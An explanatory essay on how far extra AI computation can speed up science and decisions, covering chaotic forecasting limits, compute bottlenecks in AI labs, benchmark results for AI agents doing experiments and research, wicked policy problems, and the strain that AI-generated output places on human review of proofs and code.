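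A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei takes the limits too seriously, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of them. That is fair, but getting around a limit usually requires experiments too. Researchers can't replace an animal test with a test on cells until someone has shown that the two agree, which takes time and animal testing.

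The human constraints may be the slowest to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, as well as the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

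### Chaotic systems

In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new forecast followed the old one for a while and then looked nothing like it. Lorenz had found that a tiny error in the starting numbers can grow until it makes the forecast useless, which is the defining feature of a chaotic system.

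Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A forecast then stays useful for this many days:

days = 2 × log₂(largest useful error ÷ initial error)

A forecast that starts with temperatures wrong by 0.1°C and becomes useless when they are wrong by 5°C lasts about 11 days. Halving the initial error to 0.05°C adds two days. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate as the original ones would extend the 11 days by only 20. A forecast for a year ahead would need initial errors more than 10⁵³ times smaller than 0.1°C, and temperature isn't defined that precisely, because air consists of moving molecules.

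Extra computation can't replace the missing measurements. It helps when the calculation is the main source of error, but only slowly. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes and usually requires halving the time step too, so the forecast takes 16 times as much computation. If that halved the error, a million times as much computation would extend useful forecasts by about ten days. The same slow growth limits an exhaustive search for a chess move. In forecasting, the gains stop once measurement errors outweigh errors in the calculation.

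Better measurements probably extend forecasts less in the real atmosphere. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each step to finer measurements adds less time to the forecast than the one before, and there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the instruments.

People can still answer some questions about a chaotic system. A climatologist can estimate how much rain usually falls in Paris in July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. People can also manage a system that they can't predict for long, if they can keep correcting it. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each lean as it happens, without knowing which way the bicycle will lean in a minute's time.

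Amodei suspects that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system, and that people have to manage it in a mostly decentralised way because no central planner could make sense of it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson countered that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, some of the economy's apparent unpredictability comes from missing data, which companies can collect.

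### How close people are to the limit

Forecasters of elections and wars face a similar problem, though nobody can write down equations for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of what can be known in such tasks. In chess, by contrast, all the information is on the board, so a machine can gain a huge advantage by analysing it better. Much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and better thinking can't remove that part. They therefore predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI won't be meaningfully better at forecasting or persuasion than people who use AI.

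The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how this could happen. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A lower score is better. If an event really has a chance p of happening and someone forecasts q, the average score is:

average score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster's skill. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. The 60% forecast therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over saying 50%.

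Such a small difference is also hard to measure. In this example, scores on a single election vary by far more than the difference in skill, so it would take roughly 340 similar, independent elections to be fairly sure which forecaster was better. A tie between an AI system and an expert on 50 questions would therefore be poor evidence that both had reached the limit.

One weakness of the argument is that the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with a private poll might correctly put the candidate's chance at 95%. A machine that reads every local newspaper and court filing could find facts that no human forecaster had time to find, which would change the limit. It could also forecast thousands of questions that experts never get round to, which would be useful even if it were no better than an expert on any of them.

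Persuasion is limited in a different way, because a listener may have settled interests and beliefs that no argument will shift. Even so, a speaker who knows more facts or patiently answers every objection may do better than people usually do. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. A clear AI win on a large set of forecasting questions would refute the claim that people are near the limit in forecasting. A win at persuasion would not refute that claim, since people could be close to the limit in one task and far from it in the other.

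### More tokens, few more experiments

AI companies are a good place to look for a shortage of experiments because their researchers have better access to AI thinking than almost anyone. Naam compares a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments, which suggests that the shortage is severe. The measurements come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

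The 124-fold rise makes the extra thinking look larger than it was, because it starts from a very low level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives the figure for the typical research employee since December. OpenAI reports that the median researcher made modest use of agents at the start of the year and was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. If spending rose in proportion to token use, it began at about $5 a day.

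Working time gives a different picture. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day counts as much as a person's, and agents did very little before, the total amount of work rose about fourfold:

1 human day + 3.1 agent days = 4.1 days

Experiments then grew roughly as the cube root of the work, since 4.1 to the power of a third is 1.6. Returns still diminished strongly, but much less than with the exponent of 0.1 that the token figures imply. An agent's day of work may be worth far less than a person's, in which case the work grew by less than fourfold and the returns were better still.

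More computing power also explains some of the rise in experiments. OpenAI says that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that its computing power had grown significantly as well. It expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

Two other findings suggest that computing power is already scarce at OpenAI. On 7 August the company restricted where its researchers could run Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the share of computing power that went to experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had spare machines. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months.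 The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers value agents highly and would give up staff a little more readily than computing power, but the questions were hypothetical.

A shortage of machines matters less if researchers can use thought to get more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. They used a standard economic formula, which in a simple version with equal weights is:

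progress = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can substitute for the other. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more thinking and the same computers, for one negative and one positive value of ρ.

| Increase in thinking | Good substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | Poor substitutes (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | just under 2 times |

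If thinking is a poor substitute for computing, even unlimited thinking only doubles the rate of progress in this example. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, thinking and computing were substitutes. The second version took account of the growing size of the leading models, which meant that a useful experiment needed more computing each year. In that version the two were complements, so each is of little use without the other. The data cover only four companies, in a period before agents did much research, so they aren't enough to determine which version is right.

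Some later evidence suggests that extra thinking does speed up AI research. METR estimated that an internal measure of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports this, but adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

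### A simulator that is wrong

People sometimes blame a shortage of data when they have misread the data they have. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) presents a test that separates these problems, based on the routine task of working out how well a material conducts heat and how much heat it stores.

An agent receives the results of heating one side of a plate, and a simulator that predicts how the plate's temperature should change. It can design up to four more experiments. It then adjusts the material's properties in the simulator until the predictions match the measurements, and gives a range for each property that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

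In some tasks the simulator leaves out some of the real plate's physics, such as a glued joint, heat loss through the sides, or conductivity that rises as the plate warms up. The agent can usually still find settings that match the measurements well, but those settings are wrong. In one example with a glued joint, the best match looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low.

Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times each on 93 tasks. The models mostly coped when the simulator was merely too coarse, or when they could choose the right simulator from several. The table shows some results for the 38 tasks with missing physics. An honest and careful agent's ranges should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

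| Model and reasoning setting | Ranges that contained the true value | Median tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 47,200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 49% | 7,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 90% | 95,800 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 38% | about 70,000 |

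All of the models could have run the same number of experiments, so the differences come from how they thought. In one task, the material's conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as it warmed. Opus heated the plate hard every time, got values that were too high, and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. It already had the data for a much closer estimate. Its values rose with the amount of heating, and a straight line through them, extended back to no heating, gives 0.71. Astra also ran some experiments with gentle heating, which changed the conductivity very little, and reported a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

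With more reasoning, Opus recovered by getting better at deciding which of its measurements to trust. At its maximum setting, it still ran gentle experiments in only 18% of the tasks with missing physics, compared with Astra's 70%. So a model can sometimes make up for a badly chosen experiment by thinking longer about the results, though Opus had to write about 14 times as much as Astra.

Length alone wasn't enough, since Qwen3.8 wrote 20 times as much as Astra and was usually wrong. Telling the Claude 5.5 models that the simulator might be wrong and that they should widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate brought Opus's and Sonnet's estimates about 2.5 times closer to the truth. But the models also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges missed almost as often as before.

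The agents could also predict well without understanding the material. Each had to forecast one measurement it wasn't allowed to make, and in every task with missing physics, the result fell within the ranges that Astra and the current Claude models gave. Yet several of those models were wrong about the material's properties much of the time, which their predictions alone would not have revealed.

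The study shows that the best models can notice a fault nobody warned them about, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in his newsletter *Import AI 482* as a further sign that AI-driven science is arriving. But the "real" plates were simulations with more physics in them, and the hidden faults were classic ones that experts know to look for. Even so, the agents almost never named heat loss through the sides as the cause. Astra did so in one of 33 runs and Opus in none. A fault that no scientist has yet described would presumably be harder to identify.

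### Choosing better experiments

Astra's gentle heating is an example of how thinking can reduce the need for experiments. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could do this by learning more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the important questions.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds stops a bacterium from growing, and each test takes a day. Testing the compounds one at a time will take about 512 days on average. If the compounds don't interfere with each other, a biologist can find the right one in ten days by testing a mixture of half of them, keeping whichever half contains it, and repeating.

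With more planning, it takes one day. The biologist gives each compound a number from 0 to 1,023 and writes it in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests can run at once, and together their results give the number of the compound that works. A laboratory could also finish in a day by testing all 1,024 compounds separately, but it would need about 100 times as many tests.

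The mixtures do better because each has a 50% chance of either result, so testing one gives one bit of information. A test of a single compound will almost certainly fail, so it gives only about 0.011 bits. The first mixture therefore gives as much information as roughly 90 such tests.

As in Twenty Questions, there is a minimum number of tests needed to guarantee an answer. Nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no amount of planning could guarantee finding the right compound in nine tests. The minimum falls when each measurement has more possible results and rises when measurements are unreliable. Thinking can reduce it only by ruling out some compounds in advance, for example from their chemistry, and that relies on earlier experiments.

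Real experiments rarely divide up so neatly, and how much planning helps depends on the problem. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests how well agents choose experiments in six areas, including enzymes, catalysts and magnetic alloys. Before trying it on agents, its designers compared simple programs that chose experiments in different ways. For one kind of enzyme, a careful strategy had a median discovery score of 1.16, while choosing at random scored 0.35. For a biosensor, the careful strategy scored 1.14 and a much simpler rule scored 1.05, although the simpler rule did clearly worse on a second score that measured what it learned. The designers wanted shortcuts to fail, so good choices may matter more in these problems than they usually do.

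Planning also can't make a single experiment finish sooner. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, even if it is the only trial needed. The agents that studied the mouse brain produced their leads in 32 minutes, but laboratories still have to test them. If each test takes months, choosing which lead to test first could save far more time than producing the leads faster.

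## Problems with no agreed test of a good answer

Laboratory tests will eventually show which of the mouse brain leads were right. Some problems have no such test, because people don't agree on what counts as a good answer. Scientists face this when choosing what to study next, and governments face it when deciding who should bear the burden of a new policy.

### Wicked problems

In 1973 Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, called these wicked problems. They contrasted them with tame problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the goal is clear and anyone can check whether somebody has reached it. By "wicked" they meant tricky rather than immoral. They gave ten properties, which FoAM, an arts and research network, lists on its website. Six of them bear directly on how much extra thinking can help:

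- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who describes homelessness as a shortage of houses will look for different solutions from someone who describes it as a failure of mental health care.
- It has no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Its solutions are better or worse, rather than true or false.
- It has no immediate or final test of a solution, because the effects keep spreading for years.
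- Every attempt counts. A city can't build a motorway to see what happens and then put everything back.
- Nobody can list all the possible solutions.

The other four are that every wicked problem is essentially unique, that it can be a symptom of another problem, that people can explain it in several ways and their explanation determines the solution they choose, and that planners are responsible for the harm their mistakes do.

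These properties rule out most of the methods that turn extra computation into better answers. A thousand attempts help only if a verifier can pick out a good one. Evolutionary search needs a score after each round, and Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop thinking needs an estimate of how much better the decision could get.

Few problems have all ten properties. A scientist can usually drop a bad research question and try another, but a city can't do that with a motorway. Both problems still lack an agreed test of a good answer. A problem can lack one because an answer's quality shows only years later, because experts disagree about what quality is, or because the answer helps some people at the expense of others.

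### Closing a road to cars

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close the main road through its centre to private cars and leave it to buses.

Some of the results will take years to appear. Traffic changes within weeks, but shops take longer to open or fail, and families may take ten years to move closer to a bus route. The city will also never find out what would have happened if it had left the road open. An AI system could draft a thousand plans, but the city can carry out only one. More thinking could help the system predict the results or find early signs of success, such as a change in shop rents, but it would have to learn those signs from other cities, which may differ in ways that matter.

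Suppose ten years have passed and the city has every measurement it wanted. A transport economist may call the closure a success because the average journey is shorter. A doctor may call it a failure because cars moved to streets with schools on them, and an architect may care most about whether people now spend time in the main square. Better data can settle a disagreement about how many cars moved, but not one about what makes a good city centre, so a system that scores plans has to adopt somebody's standard. If a thousand copies of a model voted, the result would mostly reflect the standard its training favours.

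The closure also creates a conflict of values. Suppose it saves 60,000 bus passengers 5 minutes a day each, while 6,000 drivers who have no useful bus lose 25 minutes each:

60,000 passengers × 5 minutes = 300,000 minutes saved

6,000 drivers × 25 minutes = 150,000 minutes lost

Someone who counts every minute equally will support the closure, while someone who thinks a minute matters more than twice as much when it is part of a large loss to one person will oppose it. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and although analysis can establish both totals and show that the decision depends on whether the weight given to those minutes is above 2, it can't determine the weight. People sometimes change their minds about the weight after hearing a good argument, but if they have heard all the arguments and still disagree, they need a vote or a negotiation to decide.

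### Research without a set question

Most of the evidence on how AI handles such problems comes from research, where agents have now written thousands of papers. Experts often disagree about which papers are good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen a quarter at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much.

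A single accepted paper is weak evidence that an AI system does good research. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the others.

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and more than 40 colleagues, reports a much larger test. In it, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, and the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments (mostly on small language models) and wrote 936 studies. Two Gemini models then rated 202 of these studies and 202 similar human preprints without being told who wrote them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a report on the Russian technology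 site iXBT, gives the average scores out of 10.

| Quality | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The lead in rigour is limited evidence about agents in general. Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are also doubtful. The two Gemini judges read only a paper's text, and all 21 text-only AI judges that Ahmad and colleagues tried failed a simple check that used papers with their words scrambled.

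Another comparison found a much larger difference in novelty than the one in the table. Times Higher Education quotes the preprint as finding that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier gives the human figure as 90% and says this comparison covered only continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. In that field, 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies instead diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

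This comparison is biased against the agents. Major conferences, which select partly for novelty, had accepted all 166 human papers, while nobody had selected the agents' 125 studies. The laboratories also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which encourages honesty but gives an agent less reason to look for a new method. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than 89 to 20, though these effects seem unlikely to explain all of it.

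The agents were much better at questions that had a test. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, and an editor there turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion. Referees that read only the text did worse, catching the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but making the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

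Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, mentions other limits. The agents did only computational research, the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

Other groups have given agents more control over what they study. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a system in which agents filed about 150 proposals, a panel scored them, and a few dozen became projects, all without human action. The work converged on the idea of building a model by enlarging a smaller trained one. Agents can evidently run a funding process, but no outside reviewers have yet judged whether the ideas they funded were good.

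### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer research questions that people had already chosen. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about controlling the personality a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a table of new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on each original paper then graded the agent's version.

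The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started well, with ideas much like the researchers' own early ones. But the agents dropped their ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither then tried a fundamentally different approach.

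The agents had criticism that largely matched the experts' but couldn't make good use of it, so the lack of an agreed test wasn't the main obstacle here. They also had enough computation, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Earlier trial runs with reasoning turned off had gone worse, so more thinking at each step helped. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that still more thinking at each step might help, but that extra days wouldn't.

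They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the opposite problem with money. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying different ideas and leaving too little to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Both models are now out of date.

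*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes the opposite claim about the research system it is named after. It reports that 72% of the system's papers met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, and concludes that the system works at the level of an expert. But the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient of the tools that Kirgis and colleagues' agents used, and it recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected. The 72% figure is weak evidence until experts have read ScientistTwo's papers.

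### Whether models can have new ideas

The lack of novelty may come from how developers train today's models. Developers can easily reward a model for a correct calculation or a working program, but rewarding an original question is much harder. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality would let developers train agents to do better research. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, which is encouraging because both papers were bad, but nobody knows whether it would recognise a good one.

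People, too, find it hard to judge novelty early. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with older models in which reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, this advantage disappeared, and reviewers gave higher ratings to the finished projects based on human ideas.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can have new ideas. A set of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, is primitive if no number in it divides another. In 1935 Paul Erdős showed that if you add up 1 ÷ (a × log a) for every number a in such a set, the total can never exceed a fixed limit. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are very large, the total can be at most slightly more than 1. This conjecture is number 1196 in the catalogue of Erdős problems.

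In 2026 the model GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, developed its idea into a general method. A simple version uses a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps moving to a smaller divisor. At each step, it divides the current number by a prime, or by a power of a prime. From 12, it can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with these chances:

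log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 28% for dividing by 2

log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 44% for dividing by 3

log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 28% for dividing by 4

The chances add up to 1 because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting its members therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable choice of starting numbers, the chance of visiting a large number a is close to 1 ÷ (a × log a), which gives the conjecture.

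The idea surprised people who knew the problem well. Jared Lichtman, a co-author of the paper who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof avoided a step that all work on the subject had taken since 1935. He compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of taste and convention. Terence Tao, another co-author, said the proof had inadvertently revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had spelled out, though he could see hints of it in earlier work. He thought this connection was worth much more than the solution to one problem. The method has also led to a proof of another conjecture from 1966 and a short proof of one that Lichtman had settled in his doctorate.

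This is a strong counterexample to the claim that models can only make small variations on existing work. But Erdős and his colleagues had chosen the question, and mathematicians could check the answer, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. People also did much of the work of finding other uses for the idea. The case shows that a model can find a new idea when given a good question, which is a different skill from finding the question.

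A direct way to separate the effects of training and scale would be to give the same research task to an older model with far more computation and to a newer model without the extra computation, and see which did more original work. The unspent budgets in Kirgis and colleagues' test suggest that the newer model would.

### Uses for extra thinking

Even when thinking can't settle a question, it can give people better options. Suppose 4,000 of the city's 6,000 drivers are night workers who travel before 6 a.m., when few buses run. If the city opened the road to cars at night, the night workers would avoid the detour and bus passengers would lose almost nothing. The other 2,000 drivers would still lose 25 minutes each, or 50,000 minutes in total. The gains would then be six times the losses instead of twice. Someone who gives large losses three times the weight would have opposed the full closure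 but could support this version.

A system that lists hundreds of options is more likely to include one like this, but a long list isn't necessarily a varied one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. The wording of the problem also affects the list. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose research questions and found that changes to the one or two sentences describing the research area coincided with large shifts in what it chose. A city that describes its problem as traffic will probably get a list of traffic solutions. It could run the system again, at little cost, with descriptions from bus passengers, night workers and shopkeepers.

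With extra thinking, AI systems can also trace, as far as the data allow, how each option would affect many different groups, including some that planners tend to forget. The agents' past mistakes in interpreting data are a reason for care here. Maier reports that in 68% of 552 summaries of studies that found no significant effect, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A city that made the same mistake might conclude that the closure won't hurt shops when it has studied too few shops to tell.

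A machine can compare a decision with thousands of earlier ones and find inconsistencies. Suppose that last year the city refused to reroute a footpath because 500 people would have lost 20 minutes a day each, although 10,000 people would have saved 2 minutes each. The total gain would have been 20,000 minutes a day and the total loss 10,000, the same ratio as for the full road closure. If the city now approves the closure, its officials should be able to explain how the cases differ. They may have a good reason, or they may decide that one of the decisions was wrong, but they can't work out which from consistency alone.

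Finally, a system can argue each side of a dispute with equal effort. This could help night workers, who rarely have time to attend a public meeting and can't afford a consultant. But someone still has to decide which arguments matter most. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the AI reviewers found the flaws the experts considered most damaging, but mixed them in with many minor ones and gave them all similar weight. In a policy dispute, the two sides may not even agree on which objections are minor.

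## Whether people can check and use the results

If an AI system drafts hundreds of plans for a road, the city has to read them. People read about 238 words a minute, and they check much more slowly than they read. So human bandwidth, the limit that extra computation was supposed to get around, still applies when somebody has to decide whether to believe the results.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

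If an expert needed a working week to check each manuscript, which would be quick for research mathematics, one person would need 14 years to check them all. Mathematicians can share the work, but only a few people may know a specialised subject well enough to help check any one paper.

Computer-checked proofs reduce the work of checking results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Readers have to check the rest. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving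 problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

Those 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the release, are only the ones in which people have found problems so far. If readers had carefully checked only a tenth of the manuscripts, and those were typical, the full number would be closer to 170. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

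Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The quality varies, though. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

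OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems, and immediately published the proof with a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the checking, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how OpenAI held back its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof until the committee of five physicists was convinced. Reading that proof at an hour a page would take one person more than half a working year.

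This is a better way to check important results, but it takes many experts. Checking the two proofs took eight leading specialists, or four per proof. At that rate, the 372 groups of results in the earlier release would need nearly 1,500.

### Twice the output and thinner review

Software companies have had this problem for longer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set its developers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. Output was counted in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

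By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. More cautiously, He and colleagues estimate that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

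As the number of pull requests grew, the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

| Kind of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore doing more careful review than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers checked much of what people did not, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

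The company's software didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that works today but that nobody at the company will understand well enough to change in two years.

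Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from accounts that run fleets of agents. The rate for such accounts was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents can't explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most of the pull requests written with AI without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds, although He and colleagues found no such increase.

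### Formal proofs

Formal proof is the best way around the shortage of reviewers, because software can check proofs that are too long for people to check reliably. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack oranges. It relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that rewrote the whole proof in a form computers could check, and they finished in 2014.

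People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about all prime numbers above 100, but a mistake makes the Lean statement apply only to even primes. There are no even primes above 100, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about them. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking it is a much smaller job. But the statement can depend on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

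Outside mathematics, deciding what to prove can take more work than proving it. A bank could prove that its software never lets an account fall below zero, but that would be the wrong thing to prove if its customers need overdrafts. Nobody knows how to turn a question like whether to close a road into a statement that could be proved.

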